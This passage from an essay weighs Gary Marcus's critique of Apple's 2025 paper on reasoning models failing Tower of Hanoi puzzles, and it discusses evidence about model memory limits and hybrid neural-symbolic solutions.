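Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks none of this would help the models. Marcus wrote about the Apple paper in *The Guardian* in June 2025, under a headline that described the puzzles as ones "a child can do", and answered the defenders elsewhere. Marcus accepts that many people fail with eight disks, but argues that they fail because their memory is small and their attention wanders, limits a computer doesn't share. People invented computers and calculators to do long, tedious work without mistakes, and nobody would keep a calculator that sometimes failed to carry the one just because schoolchildren make the same mistake. Simon had a program solving this puzzle in 1957. If an enormously expensive system in 2025 can't do it reliably, Marcus argues, it is a poor candidate for general intelligence, which ought to combine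 human flexibility with a computer's reliability.

Much of this is right. A bank that wants a procedure carried out 10,000 times doesn't care that its clerks would also make mistakes.

The premise about memory is weaker. Guo and colleagues' long log of moves between slots is close to Apple's format. Strong models often failed on it, but they made no mistakes once they had a snapshot of the final state. An Apple-style answer is a log without snapshots, so the models do have a memory problem, though it differs from the one people have. Marcus could fairly reply that a system with such a problem is badly designed for this work, but that criticizes the design of its memory and doesn't settle how well it reasons.

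Many readers took the Apple paper to show that reasoning models don't really reason, but that follows only if anything able to reason would pass the test. If people working without paper fail at eight disks, that premise is false, whatever the reason they fail. Marcus's point about why people fail means that their failure doesn't excuse the models', but it doesn't make the premise true. It supports a different conclusion, that language models working alone were unreliable at long exact procedures in 2025, and the evidence for that is good.

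The best evidence for Marcus is that models kept failing even when Su's software showed them the pegs after every move, which a shortage of memory can't explain. The best evidence against him is the 20-disk solution, but he might claim that as support too. Ordinary code tracked the disks and counted the votes while the language model chose the moves, and Marcus has argued for years that AI needs this kind of mixture of neural networks and conventional programs.
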